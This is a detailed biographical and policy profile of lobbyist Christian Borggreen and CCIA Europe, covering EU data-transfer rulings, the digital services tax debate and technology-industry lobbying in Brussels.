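# Christian Borggreen's career in technology policy and his years at CCIA Europe

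## CCIA, its members and its Brussels office

Christian Borggreen is a technology-policy specialist. He worked for the United Nations, the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU and the U.S. Mission to the EU before joining the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) in August 2014. He ran its Brussels office, CCIA Europe, from August 2017 until 2023, then moved to Akamai Technologies, an American company that delivers and protects internet traffic. Some profiles are out of date. *Christian Borggreen*, a biography on the website of the Brussels economics think tank Bruegel, still lists him as head of the office, although CCIA (2023) announced Daniel Friedlaender as the office's new head in September 2023.

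CCIA is a trade association with its main office in Washington. Companies pay it to represent their shared interests to lawmakers and the public. By CCIA's own timeline, the heads of seven technology companies started it in 1972, and its early campaigns were against dominant firms. In 1973 and 1974 it won open records in the U.S. Justice Department's antitrust case against IBM and submitted a paper on IBM's conduct in the mainframe business. It later played a leading part in the inquiry after which the U.S. telecoms regulator made phone carriers open their networks to computer services, and it worked with regulators before a judge ruled in 1999 that Microsoft had abused its monopoly in PC operating systems. CCIA also uses the timeline to credit the enforcement of the IBM case with the rise of the whole software industry and of Silicon Valley, which is a generous account of its own influence.

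The association's stated aims are open markets, open systems and open networks. "Open systems" means, roughly, that products from different makers should work together. In 1992, for example, CCIA filed a brief in *Sega v. Accolade*, a U.S. case about whether a games company could take apart a rival's software to make its own games run on the rival's console. The court held that it could if there was no other way to make the games compatible.

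These aims have changed little in fifty years, but CCIA's membership has changed. When CCIA (2017) announced Borggreen's promotion, its president, Ed Black, recalled the fights with IBM and AT&T and presented competition policy as the association's founding cause. By then, its members included companies that regulators regarded as dominant. Even so, CCIA still favours applying general competition law to past conduct, as the IBM and Microsoft cases did, over rules that bind large platforms in advance, such as the EU's Digital Markets Act.

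CCIA took an interest in EU law years before it opened its Brussels office in 2009. According to its timeline, it was fighting over software patents in the European Parliament in 2003. The office is on the Rue de la Loi, the same street as the Commission's headquarters.

### Who the members are

In January 2021, in the fourth year of Borggreen's term, CCIA listed 27 members on its website. They included the American giants Amazon, Facebook (now Meta), Google and Intel, as well as Waymo, a maker of self-driving cars owned by Google's parent company. Many of the others were internet and software firms, mostly American, including Twitter, Uber, eBay, Pinterest, Stripe, Mozilla, Cloudflare and Intuit. Samsung, from South Korea, and Rakuten, from Japan, were also members.

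Apple and Microsoft were not members of CCIA, although newspapers sometimes describe it as the voice of "Big Tech". Akamai, Borggreen's later employer, was not a member either, but its competitor Cloudflare was.

Few of the members were European. BT Group, the telecom operator, is British, and the United Kingdom had left the EU a year earlier. Wolt, a food-delivery company, came from Finland, and Guardtime, a security firm, began in Estonia. Even counting Stripe, which has Irish founders and headquarters in both Dublin and San Francisco, companies with roots in the EU made up only a small part of an association whose Brussels office spoke about the interests of the European digital economy. The office therefore had most reason to worry about costs to companies from outside the EU. This does not make its arguments wrong, since an American cloud provider may have many European customers.

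The membership has changed since 2021. Apple and the VPN service NordVPN, whose parent company comes from Lithuania, had joined by December 2025. Amazon, Intel, Samsung and BT were still members then. Cloudflare still names CCIA among its trade associations. The American company DoorDash bought Wolt, one of the few EU firms on the 2021 list, in 2022. The newest European member is Nscale, a British company that builds data centres for AI. CCIA (2026) welcomed it in March 2026 as a source of technical knowledge about AI infrastructure.

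### How an EU law is made, and where lobbyists come in

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes most EU laws. The draft then goes to the directly elected European Parliament and to the Council, which is made up of ministers from the national governments. Each works out its own amendments, negotiators from both meet with the Commission to settle the differences, and the law passes only if Parliament and Council approve the same text. For tax laws, the Council generally decides after consulting Parliament, and any single government can block the result. A trade association tries to be heard at every stage. It answers the Commission's consultations before a proposal exists, when the text is easiest to change. It later suggests amendments to the members of Parliament who steer the draft through committee, and approaches the Council through national ministries. Its work continues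 after the vote, because the Commission often writes the guidance that determines what a law means in practice.

The EU Transparency Register is a public database in which lobbying organisations declare their clients or members, staff and spending. Under its guidelines, Commissioners and their private offices may meet only registered lobbyists. An organisation must also register before its staff can apply for long-term passes to Parliament or speak at public hearings of parliamentary committees.

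CCIA's register entry describes a small operation. LobbyFacts' *Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA)*, a data card that draws on the register, puts its EU lobbying costs for 2018, Borggreen's first full year in charge, at between €400,000 and €499,999. It lists four full-time lobbyists, five people with passes to Parliament and 49 meetings with the Commission. CCIA declared the spending and staff figures itself, and LobbyFacts warned that they looked unusually high and might be overstated. Either way, a handful of people had to cover copyright, competition, tax, data protection, government surveillance, trade and telecoms.

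The office later had specialists for narrower subjects. In January 2023, while Borggreen was still its head, CCIA (2023) announced that it had hired Claudia Canelles to manage its work on the liability of online services for what their users post. Her subjects included content moderation, political advertising and the fight against child sexual abuse material.

The Irish lobbying register gives examples of CCIA Europe's work in national capitals. Lobbying.ie's *Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA Europe)* records a meeting with officials of the Irish communications department about telecom rules, the energy efficiency of data centres and battery replacement in devices. Another entry records a discussion with a member of the Irish parliament about the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and the time companies would have to comply. Neither entry's subject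 list shows what CCIA asked for or whether it got it. Both meetings concerned EU policy but took place at national level, so a count of meetings in Brussels would miss them.

Publications are the more visible part of the job, and CCIA times them carefully. It recently released a study in Dublin on the day EU digital and telecoms ministers met in Ireland. The study put the cost of a proposed EU law on cloud computing and AI at €115 billion, six times the Commission's estimate. As the largest telecom operators gathered in Brussels, CCIA published another release on the payments that operators want from companies whose content travels over their networks. Both appeared after Borggreen left. A minister who reads such a figure on the morning of a meeting has little chance to check it, and it is sensible to ask who commissioned the study before relying on the number.

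### How to read a statement "attributed to" an officer

Much of the public record of Borggreen's years at CCIA consists of press statements. Each has a line stating that the following "can be attributed to" a named officer, then his title and the quotation. Journalists can see from this whom to name, but not who drafted the words or whether the officer would have chosen them if speaking for himself.

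A statement by the head of CCIA's Brussels office shows the position that the association wanted on the record. CCIA describes its task as advocating on behalf of its members for their industries' collective interests, so such a statement is most naturally read as a position the members had agreed on or could at least accept. Borggreen may well have believed what he said, since people tend to take jobs with organisations they broadly agree with, but statements he made as part of his job are not enough to establish his private opinions.

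Borggreen and CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, both used house language, and their quotations would be hard to tell apart. In January 2023 the standard description of the office's work gave its goal as "balanced and well-informed policy making", and Borggreen called for "effective and balanced" EU technology policy in the same release. Eight months later, Schruers again asked for "balanced and well-informed" policy when he welcomed Friedlaender.

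A joint position also does not show what each member wanted. The 2021 list included BT, which runs telecom networks, and Google and Facebook, which send enormous amounts of traffic over such networks. A single position on whether content companies should pay telecom operators, for example, is unlikely to have suited all of them equally well. Members benefit from association statements partly because these conceal such disagreements, so lawmakers hear one answer from the industry and no company has to defend it alone.

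### The argument over technology lobbying

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate influence on politics, criticise this arrangement in *The Lobby Network* (2021). They argue that the largest technology companies have disproportionate access to policymakers and that a wide network of think tanks and other third parties amplifies the companies' message. A company can lobby under its own name and also pay several associations to make the same case to officials. LobbyControl's *lobby network of the top 20 companies* includes CCIA, the Business Software Alliance, the general employers' group BusinessEurope and several research institutes.

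Overlapping memberships are easy to find. Cloudflare, which is far from the largest company in CCIA, belongs to at least seven trade associations around the world, including CCIA, the Business Software Alliance and eco, a German internet-industry group. Several associations can therefore represent the same company's position. This may not mislead officials, because membership lists are public and people who work on digital policy in Brussels generally know which companies belong to which associations.

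Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobby power in Brussels continues to grow* (2023) put the technology industry's annual spending on EU lobbying at €113 million, up from €97 million in 2021, across 651 companies and associations. Kroet's *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* (2025) reported that the two groups' total had reached €151 million by October 2025, and TechCentral.ie (2025) gave the number of registered organisations as 733. Borggreen's term as head therefore covered part of this rise, while the EU was writing several major laws for the industry.

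The latest edition, LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), counts only organisations that declare at least €1 million a year. This is a narrower group than in the earlier editions, so the totals are not comparable. The 23 technology companies and associations it includes declare €73 million between them, 57.8% more than in 2020 and ahead of finance at €66.75 million and energy at €52 million. Meta declares more than €10 million, Amazon €9 million and Apple €8 million.

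CCIA declared at most half a million euros for 2018, about a twentieth of what Meta alone declares now. The years differ, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that a large member does not need CCIA for the extra money. The association adds a claim to speak for an industry and the chance to appear on the same letterhead as smaller and less controversial companies.

Organisations declare all these figures themselves, and LobbyControl complains that the register contains inaccurate data and has too few staff to check it. Among 189 corporate entries of €1 million or more, it found at least 16 that seemed implausibly high, and it suspects some large lobby groups of declaring too little. The upward trend is probably real, since it appears in every edition, but the totals are less reliable than their decimal places imply.

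LobbyControl also says that the Digital Omnibus, a package the Commission published in November 2025 to loosen parts of the AI Act and the EU's data-protection rules, closely mirrors the demands of large technology companies and associations such as CCIA. The package came out two years after Borggreen left. The resemblance is also limited evidence of industry influence, because the Commission may have had its own reasons for wanting the same changes. LobbyControl itself notes that a report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, a Commission adviser, had already identified the same laws for deregulation in September 2024.

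CCIA defends its work on the grounds that lawmakers need its members' knowledge. According to the January 2023 release, the Brussels team seeks to improve understanding of the industry and to share the sector's "collective expertise". The argument is reasonable, because a law on content moderation or cloud security can fail for technical reasons that an official in Brussels cannot see. An association can gather the knowledge of many companies, though it also has an interest in which facts it passes on.

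Some critics accept most of that defence. While the EU was negotiating its platform laws, the campaign group Global Witness wrote that technology companies have deep expertise on digital issues, that the laws would affect them directly and that lawmakers should hear their views. It objected to how much more access they had than everyone else. Expertise is a good reason to invite companies, but it does not explain why so few other groups attended five Commission workshops on a later package, the Digital Omnibus. LobbyControl counted 138 participants, of which 114 were companies and nine were civil society organisations.

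## Education and posts up to 2017

Borggreen holds a master's degree in public administration and, according to his Bruegel biography, studied for it in the United States, Argentina, Italy and Denmark. Neither the biography nor CCIA's announcements about him name the university that awarded the degree. He speaks English, Danish and French fluently and can hold a conversation in Spanish, Italian and German.

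The Org, a website that publishes companies' organisation charts, also lists an executive master in international association management from the Solvay Brussels School of Economics and Management and a course on "Intelligent Risk-Taking" at the Yale School of Management. His biographies at Bruegel and CCIA mention neither. Both would suit someone who runs a trade association, but The Org is a weak source for the rest of his CV because it gets his CCIA title wrong, giving one nearly identical to his later title at Akamai.

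### The United Nations, AmCham EU and the U.S. Mission

Borggreen began his career at the United Nations in New York and Santiago de Chile, where he worked on digital and economic development. Bruegel gives no dates or job titles for this period. The Org lists a UN internship in 2006, which may have been one of these two posts.

From 2008 to 2010 he managed digital policy advocacy at the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU (AmCham EU), a Brussels group that represents American companies doing business in Europe. He later did the same kind of work at CCIA.

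In 2010 he moved to the U.S. diplomatic mission to the EU, where he stayed until 2014. When CCIA introduced him publicly as a new employee in 2014, it called him a "Senior Policy Advisor" who had led the U.S. government's advocacy on internet issues. Bruegel and a later CCIA notice describe a lesser role. They give his title as "Policy Advisor" and say he advised senior State Department officials on digital policy.

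According to Bruegel's biography, he also played a "key role" in bringing the United States and the EU closer on internet governance and in promoting "interoperability" in data privacy. Speakers often supply such biographies themselves. The ambassador gave two long speeches on these subjects without mentioning Borggreen, but ambassadors seldom thank their advisers in speeches. The speeches show what the Mission wanted while he worked there, but not which arguments were his.

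### What the Mission argued on data protection

In January 2012 the Commission proposed what became the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), to replace the EU's 1995 data-protection directive. American officials had started objecting before the proposal was public. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital-rights groups, reported in *US lobbying against draft Data Protection Regulation* (2011) that senior U.S. Commerce Department officials had telephoned top Commission staff, and that an "informal note" criticising a leaked draft was circulating in Brussels.

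After the proposal was released, the U.S. envoy said the goal should be two "interoperable" systems, according to AFP's *US cautions EU against costly online data privacy rules* (2012). In this debate, "interoperable" meant each side would keep its own privacy laws and accept the other's as good enough for data to cross the Atlantic.

The ambassador, William Kennard, set out the position in a December 2012 speech that the law firm Hogan Lovells reprinted as *US Government Tells EU*. He objected that the Commission would judge foreign privacy systems by their resemblance to Europe's, so a system built differently could fail even if it worked well. He argued that if companies always had to obtain explicit consent, users would face so many requests that they would click through them without reading. He thought 24 hours was often too short to detect a data breach and work out its extent. He also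 objected to making a company responsible for erasing personal data that others had already copied from it.

Viviane Reding, the commissioner in charge of the reform, wrote to Kennard to correct him. Campaigners obtained her letter, and Access Now's *FOIA documents reveal intensity of US lobbying against the DPR* quotes from it. Kennard had spoken of explicit consent "in all circumstances", but consent was only one of six legal grounds on which a company could use personal data. Reding asked him to avoid such errors. She was right about the text, though his worry about consent fatigue still applied wherever a company relied on consent.

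A lobbying paper with similar arguments circulated in Brussels the next month. EDRi's *US lobbying against the data protection reform intensifies* (2013) noted that the paper had no letterhead or named author. Stanley (2013), in *US Government Busy in Europe Defending Interests of Advertisers, Security Agencies*, and Papers, Please!'s *US cites ICCPR in its lobbying against reform of EU privacy law* (2013) both attributed it to the U.S. Mission. The attribution is plausible because the paper repeats Kennard's points on interoperability and breach notices. Stanley, of the American Civil Liberties Union, read "interoperability" as a request that Europe weaken its protections while the United States left its own unchanged. Nothing connects Borggreen personally with the paper.

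Kennard also said in his speech that critics misunderstood the Patriot Act, the main U.S. counter-terrorism law of 2001, and that the United States did not discriminate by nationality when people went to court for access to data from criminal investigations. The Mission's web page on *Data Privacy and Protection* had a paper disputing five such "myths". Six months after the speech, Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the U.S. National Security Agency (NSA), undermined these assurances by disclosing the agency's surveillance programmes.

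### What it argued on internet governance

The Mission's other major subject was who should set the rules for the internet. Governments were due to revise a 1988 treaty on international telecommunications in late 2012, at a conference of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecoms agency. ETNO, the association of Europe's large telecom operators, wanted the new treaty to make possible a "sender-network pays" system, in which the network that sends traffic pays the network that delivers it.

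In *Today's Internet Model Works*, Kennard (2012), a former chair of the U.S. telecoms regulator, told the operators at their own conference that Washington would oppose this. His objections were largely practical. He argued that a treaty body could not manage internet payments because they pass through thousands of networks, and he estimated that 90% of the agreements to exchange traffic rested on a handshake. Content companies could avoid the fees by storing copies of their material in Europe, and high fees would make it harder for poor countries to get content. He also warned that undemocratic governments might welcome new ITU powers because they wanted more control over the internet.

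He conceded that far more traffic flowed from the United States to Europe than the other way, but he thought the remedy was a single European digital market that would produce more of its own content. The operators revived the idea of such payments a decade later, when Borggreen was running CCIA Europe.

The United States refused to sign the treaty in December 2012. According to the U.S. Mission to the EU's *Science, Technology and Innovation* page, about 20 countries did the same, including Britain. Britain was then an EU member, so there was at least some of the transatlantic agreement mentioned in Borggreen's biography. Outsiders cannot tell how much of it he brought about.

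### Joining CCIA

CCIA announced his appointment on 21 July 2014, and he started in August as Director of International Digital Economy Policy. He was to lead the Brussels office's work on digital trade, internet governance and "a number of data-related areas". He would also represent the association at the World Trade Organization, the ITU, the OECD and the Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN meeting where governments, companies and campaigners discuss internet policy. Ed Black emphasised Borggreen's existing contacts in such bodies.

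CCIA also varied his title, calling him "CCIA Europe Director" in its 2015 press releases and "Director of International Policy" in its 2017 notice. The 2015 title is easy to misread, because he was a director in the Brussels office but not yet its head. James Waterworth, a vice president, headed the office until 2017.

The new job required little change of view. Kennard had said in December 2012 that the value of Safe Harbour, the EU-U.S. arrangement for transferring personal data, "cannot be overstated". Borggreen's first major policy issue at CCIA was defending such transfers.

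### Why EU law restricts data transfers, and how Safe Harbour got round it

Under the 1995 directive, companies could send personal data outside the EU only if the destination country ensured an "adequate" level of protection, with a few exceptions such as clear consent or suitable contract clauses. Without such a restriction, a company could escape EU privacy law by processing its data elsewhere.

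The United States was a problem because it had no general privacy law. Weiss and Archick (2015) write in *The EU-U.S. Safe Harbor Agreement on Personal Data Privacy*, a report for the U.S. Congress, that Americans may generally collect and use personal data unless it causes harm or a law forbids it, while in Europe every use needs a legal basis.

In 2000 the EU and the United States agreed on a way for individual U.S. companies to qualify as offering adequate data protection, even though the country as a whole did not. The U.S. Commerce Department wrote seven principles that required companies, for example, to tell people why they were collecting data, let them opt out of certain uses, keep the data secure, and let people see and correct it. A company promised in its public privacy policy to follow the principles and certified this to the Commerce Department every year. If it broke the promise,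 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the U.S. consumer-protection agency, could pursue it for deceiving consumers. The European Commission then declared that participating companies offered adequate protection. Banks and telecom carriers could not join because the FTC had no power over them.

Enforcement was weak. The European Commission, in *The Functioning of the Safe Harbour from the Perspective of EU Citizens* (2013), found that about 10% of the companies claiming membership were not on the official list. Weiss and Archick report a common complaint that the FTC had acted against only ten companies in the first 13 years, although the total had reached 40 by October 2015. The principles also had an exception for national security, which drew little attention outside privacy circles before Snowden's disclosures.

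### The ruling of 6 October 2015

Maximillian Schrems, an Austrian, had used Facebook since 2008. Facebook's Irish subsidiary sent some or all of his data to servers in the United States. After the Snowden disclosures, he complained to the Irish data-protection authority that American law did not protect this data from surveillance. The authority rejected the complaint, chiefly because the Commission had already declared Safe Harbour adequate. Schrems went to the Irish High Court, which asked the EU's top court whether a Commission decision could bind a national authority when it received such a complaint.

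It could not, according to *The Court of Justice declares that the Commission's US Safe Harbour Decision* (2015), the summary that the Court of Justice of the European Union issued with its judgment. National authorities must examine such complaints independently, but only the Court of Justice can annul a Commission decision. The court then examined whether the decision was valid, which the Irish judges had not asked it to do.

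*Maximillian Schrems v Data Protection Commissioner* (2015), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, depends on the meaning of "adequate". The judges held that a foreign country's own law or international commitments must ensure protection "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, though not identical. The European Commission had never made such a finding about the United States. It had looked only at the Safe Harbour principles, which bound companies and not the American government. Companies had to disregard those principles when U.S. security agencies demanded data. The Commission's decision did not mention any limits on those demands or any effective way for a European to challenge them. The Federal Trade Commission could not help because it dealt only with commercial disputes.

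The judges added that a law giving authorities general access to the content of people's communications compromises the essence of the right to private life. They annulled the decision with immediate effect.

Weiss and Archick summarise the judgment as a finding that U.S. data protection is inadequate, which slightly overstates it. The court faulted the Commission for never establishing that American protection was adequate, and said it had no need to examine the content of the principles. Companies that had followed every principle still lost their legal basis, which only governments could restore.

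### How many firms relied on it

The Commission counted 3,246 certified companies in September 2013, up from 400 in 2004. By the time of the ruling, CCIA put the number at more than 4,000, and Weiss and Archick put it at about 4,500. CCIA called them "European and International companies". The Commission described them as mainly American companies serving the EU market, along with subsidiaries of some European firms such as Nokia and Bayer.

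About 60% of the companies had 250 employees or fewer, so CCIA was right that most were small or medium-sized. But a count of companies does not show which ones moved the most data. CCIA's members included Facebook, whose transfers had started the case.

### What Borggreen said

CCIA published Borggreen's statement on the day of the ruling, in *European Top Court Invalidates Safe Harbor, Industry Calls For Predictable Rules* (2015). He said that the decision created uncertainty and would hurt Europe's economy, with smaller companies and their customers suffering most. He asked the Commission for immediate guidance and the negotiators for a "safer Safe Harbor" that addressed the court's concerns. He warned that the EU must not become a "disconnected island in a global digital economy". He did not dispute the court's reasoning or mention surveillance.

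Weiss and Archick's findings support his point about smaller companies. They found that each remaining legal alternative was awkward to use. Standard contract clauses, which Google and Microsoft already used, took time and money to arrange with every partner. Binding corporate rules covered only transfers within one company and could take up to two years to set up. Consent had to be specific and freely given, which was difficult for companies that handled employees' records.

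The economic figure in the same release is much weaker. CCIA wrote, outside Borggreen's quotation, that a disruption of services trade and data flows could cut EU GDP by up to 1.3%. The Commission had explained in its review that this figure came from a 2013 study for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which estimated a loss of 0.8% to 1.3% if Safe Harbour, contract clauses and binding corporate rules all disappeared. The court had annulled only Safe Harbour. CCIA's wording was literally correct, but a reader would naturally have taken 1.3% as the possible loss from the ruling.

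A week later, 23 industry associations wrote to Jean-Claude Juncker, the Commission's president. According to CCIA's *Major Industry Groups Call For Guidance And Transition Period After Safe Harbour* (2015), they wanted legal guidance, consistent enforcement across the EU and time to adapt. Associations of drug makers and publishers signed alongside technology groups, which supported the claim that the problem extended well beyond the technology industry. Borggreen said that the ruling had caught thousands of companies "off-guard". This was probably true of small firms, but less so of anyone who had followed the issue. The Commission had published its criticisms of Safe Harbour in 2013 and, according to the European Commission (2015), had been negotiating a stronger arrangement with Washington since January 2014. The court's adviser, the advocate general, had recommended annulment two weeks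 before the judgment.

The Commission issued its guidance on 6 November, confirming that companies could use the other legal tools, and gave itself three months to agree on a replacement. In CCIA's *European Commission Issues Guidance On Transatlantic Data Flows, Wants Quick Agreement* (2015), Borggreen welcomed the guidance and hoped companies would not have to wait that long. National data-protection authorities had threatened coordinated enforcement if there was no solution by the end of January 2016.

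### The privacy campaigners' answer

Those authorities had welcomed the ruling as a "milestone decision" in the Article 29 Working Party's *The Court of Justice of the European Union invalidates the EU Commission* (2015). Joe McNamee, director of the campaign group EDRi, said in *Fifteen years late, Safe Harbor hits the rocks* (2015) that Safe Harbour was "flawed in principle and flawed in practice". EDRi argued that companies had known about the flaws for years and had gambled that nobody would bring a case. It also accused them of plucking "absurd numbers out of thin air" about the cost of giving the scheme up. CCIA's 1.3% figure did have a published source, but the complaint was partly fair because the figure described a much larger disruption than the loss of Safe Harbour.

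Next TV's *Court Invalidates EU-U.S. Safe Harbor Data Agreement* included statements from Borggreen and the TransAtlantic Consumer Dialogue, a coalition of consumer groups. Borggreen wanted a better version of Safe Harbour. The coalition called it a poorly enforced voluntary system and said that the United States needed a general privacy law, without which it doubted any arrangement could work.

New America's *NSA Surveillance Deals US Tech Sector a Serious Blow in European Court* (2015) came closer to combining the two positions. The Washington think tank agreed that the ruling could seriously damage America's internet economy, but it blamed NSA surveillance and called the judgment a victory for human rights. On this view, the companies' dispute was really with their own government. CCIA acted on part of that argument in Washington. On 20 October it applauded the House of Representatives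 for passing a bill to let EU citizens sue over some misuse of their data by U.S. agencies. The bill addressed one of the court's objections, the lack of a legal remedy, but did not limit the surveillance itself. Privacy Shield replaced Safe Harbour in 2016, and the same court struck it down four years later.

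## Head of CCIA Europe, 2017 to 2020

On 1 August 2017, CCIA promoted Borggreen to Vice President and head of CCIA Europe. He succeeded James Waterworth, who went to work for a member company that CCIA did not name.

The new line-up also included Jakob Kucharczyk, a specialist in EU competition law who had been Brussels director since 2010 and now became Vice President for Competition Policy. CCIA hired Victoria Chatzi as a policy assistant from Greece's mission to the EU, where she had followed the Commission's digital proposals, including its copyright reform.

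As head, Borggreen commented on whatever digital law was under discussion and sought allies outside the technology industry. When telecom providers, startups and technology companies wrote a joint letter about the copyright reform and other proposals, CCIA quoted him as hoping that leaders would notice how many kinds of companies were warning that the proposals were "running dangerously off course". Telecom operators were useful allies on copyright, even though the largest of them had wanted content companies to pay for internet traffic.

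### The digital services tax

Tax became one of his main subjects in 2018. A country can normally tax a foreign company's profits only if the company has a physical presence there, but an online platform can earn advertising money from millions of users in a country where it has no office. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Directive* (2018) argued that these users create part of a platform's value by supplying data and attracting other users, and that their country should therefore be able to tax some of the proceeds.

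The Commission preferred to let countries tax the profits of any company with a large enough digital presence. According to the Tax Foundation's *A Summary of Criticisms of the EU Digital Tax*, a company would qualify in a member state if it had €7 million in annual revenue, more than 100,000 users or more than 3,000 business contracts for digital services. This reform would take years, so on 21 March 2018 the Commission also proposed a temporary digital services tax.

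The tax would be 3% of gross revenue, excluding VAT, from showing users targeted advertisements, running platforms where users find and deal with one another, and selling data about users. It would apply only to companies with more than €750 million in worldwide revenue and more than €50 million in taxable revenue in the EU. The money would go to the countries where the users were, which companies would generally determine from the IP addresses of users' devices. The Commission expected the tax to raise about €5 billion a year.

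The tax would have exempted payment services, messaging services, a shop's sales through its own website, and the supply of films, music or games by a company that held the rights. An online retailer that also ran a marketplace would therefore have paid nothing on the goods it sold itself, but 3% on the fees it charged other sellers.

A revenue tax is charged before costs are deducted, so the share of profit it takes depends on a company's profit margin. On €1 billion of taxed revenue, every company owes €30 million. A company with a 5% margin has made €50 million, so the tax takes 60% of its profit. At a 40% margin, the profit is €400 million and the tax takes 7.5%. A company that has lost money still owes €30 million.

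The Tax Foundation, an American think tank that opposed the plan, warned that some low-margin companies could face effective marginal rates above 50%. The Tax Justice Network (2018), which campaigns against tax avoidance, estimated that for several major digital companies the tax would roughly equal a 10% corporation tax, which implies a profit margin of about 30%. Both could be right, since the tax would be modest for a very profitable advertising business and severe for a marketplace that had passed the thresholds but earned little profit.

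These sums assume that the company bears the tax itself. CCIA worried that platforms would pass the cost on to European businesses, and the Tax Foundation expected advertisers and online sellers to pay much of it. If they did, the platforms' profits would fall by less than in the example, and some of the bill would reach firms far too small to owe the tax directly. The complaints about thin margins and passed-on costs are both reasonable, but the first applies less to a company that passes on more of the tax.

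### What Borggreen objected to

On 16 March the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that runs the main international tax talks, published an interim report on taxing digital business. In a CCIA press statement, Borggreen welcomed the report and criticised "unilateral actions aimed at online platforms for political reasons". Five days later, when the Commission published its tax proposal, CCIA quoted him calling the tax "discriminatory". He said it ignored a "global consensus" against singling out the digital economy, and asked the EU to pursue reform through the OECD.

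"Global consensus" was too strong. The OECD did think it would be "difficult, if not impossible" to separate the digital economy from the rest, but Germany, France, Italy and Spain had jointly asked in September 2017 for a tax on digital companies' turnover. CCIA also said that the OECD had criticised the EU's measures in its report, but the passages CCIA quoted were milder. In them, the OECD declined to recommend interim taxes because countries disagreed about whether they were needed. The OECD also warned that "a proliferation of different interim measures would be undesirable", which was close to the Commission's argument for one EU tax. Ten member states already had national measures or firm plans for them.

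The Commission agreed with Borggreen that a global solution would be best. They differed over what governments should do while they waited for one.

In March, Borggreen complained that the tax discriminated against online platforms by treating them differently from other businesses. Its thresholds applied regardless of a company's nationality, but the Tax Foundation argued that it would work like a tariff because companies based outside the EU would pay most of it. Some European companies also opposed the tax. WIC News' *European tech leaders warn against EU digital services tax* reported that the heads of 16 technology companies, including Spotify, Booking.com and Zalando, had written to finance ministers. Their opposition supported CCIA's claim that the tax would hurt European business, but it also made the tax look less like a measure against American companies alone.

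### Did digital companies pay less tax?

Borggreen also said on 21 March that digital companies paid "as high of an effective corporate tax rate as traditional companies". The effective rate is the share of profit a company pays in tax after reliefs. By contrast, the Commission's figures, which EUbusiness reproduced, showed an average rate of 9.5% for digital businesses and 23.2% for traditional ones.

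In *Digital Companies and Their Fair Share of Taxes* (2018), Bauer, an economist at the Brussels think tank ECIPE, challenged the Commission's reasoning. According to the Tax Foundation, he found five-year average tax rates of 29.1% for digital companies and 27.1% for traditional ones. *An EU Inconvenient Truth*, a post on CCIA's Disruptive Competition Project blog, made the same case, giving a range of 26.8% to 29.4% for digital companies.

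The figures differ so much mainly because the Commission's came from hypothetical companies and Bauer's from real, publicly listed ones. The Tax Foundation adds that an author of the study behind the Commission's figures publicly disputed how the Commission had used them. Borggreen therefore had the better evidence on the rates large companies actually paid. His wording was also more careful than that of CCIA's 16 March release, which said digital companies paid a higher rate. A difference of two percentage points between the averages for two groups of large companies is weak evidence for that claim.

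But the Commission also had an argument about where companies pay tax, which his claim did not answer. A company can pay 29% of its worldwide profit in tax and almost none of that tax in the countries where its users live. Equal overall rates would show that digital companies were not undertaxed in total, but not that the right countries were collecting the money.

### From deadlock to the EU budget

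The tax needed the approval of every EU government. Lawmakers in the Netherlands, Ireland, Malta and Denmark objected that it intruded on national tax powers, and Finland's finance minister said it would cost his country more to run than it would raise. On 3 December 2018, the day before finance ministers met to discuss the tax, Borggreen urged them in CCIA's *European Finance Ministers Should Focus on Global Tax Reform, Not Unilateral Actions* (2018) to work on global reform instead of "rushed, unilateral actions".

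France and Germany then proposed a late compromise. CCIA's *New EU Digital Tax Proposal Raises New Concerns* (2018) explained that the compromise limited the EU tax to advertising, let countries tax more if they wished, and would lapse if a global agreement became EU law before 2021. Some ministers disliked any such tax, while others thought the narrower version might not be worth the cost of collecting it. They reached no decision, though Borggreen found it "encouraging that Ministers have decided to think again". The Council never agreed on the proposal.

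CCIA had helped to oppose an EU digital tax, but its members then faced national ones in France, Italy, Spain and Britain, the patchwork that the Commission had warned about. Britain's tax raised £944 million in 2025-26. In July 2021 the Commission postponed a new plan for an EU digital levy to give the OECD talks a chance. Borggreen welcomed the delay and, according to CCIA, urged all countries to remove their digital taxes "immediately", as the emerging global framework foresaw. Seeking an OECD agreement was sensible in principle, but the part of the talks meant to replace these taxes later stalled, so most of the national taxes stayed.

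The idea of an EU digital tax also came back. In July 2025 the Commission left one out of its plans for the next long-term budget, according to Bloomberg's *EU Proposes Corporate Tax, Ditches Bloc-Wide DST in New Budget* (2025). The European Parliament asked for one the following spring. In June 2026 President Trump threatened 100% tariffs on countries that taxed American technology companies. By September a small group of governments thought an EU tax worth considering, while several others raised "geopolitical concerns", Euronews (2026) reported.

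On 21 November 2026 António Costa, who chairs the meetings of EU leaders, proposed a tax with the same 3% rate and thresholds as in 2018. Stanciuc (2026), in *Tech lobby CCIA urges EU leaders to reject a 3% digital services*, put the expected revenue at €5.9 billion a year. This time the money would go to the EU budget, and the tax would replace a proposed general levy on company revenues. Borggreen's successor, Daniel Friedlaender, again called it discriminatory. After the leaders met on 26 November, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said the tax had "broad support", according to The Brussels Times' *EU budget talks eye digital tax amid Ukraine aid and tough cuts* (2026). New sources of EU revenue need every government's consent, however, and the leaders had not yet agreed on the budget.

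### The end of Privacy Shield

On 16 July 2020 the Court of Justice annulled Privacy Shield in a case that continued Maximillian Schrems's complaint about Facebook. Privacy Shield had added two things to the promises companies made under Safe Harbour: letters from U.S. departments about the limits on surveillance, and an ombudsperson in the State Department to handle Europeans' complaints. Both were weak, according to Bruegel's *New challenges to transfers of personal data from the EU*. The letters described current practice without promising to keep to it, and the ombudsperson's post was vacant until June 2019.

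The court gave two reasons. First, U.S. law did not limit surveillance of foreigners to what was strictly necessary. The American court overseeing this surveillance approved whole programmes without examining individual targets. Second, Europeans had no effective legal remedy. The ombudsperson was not independent of the government, being part of the State Department, and could not give the intelligence agencies binding orders.

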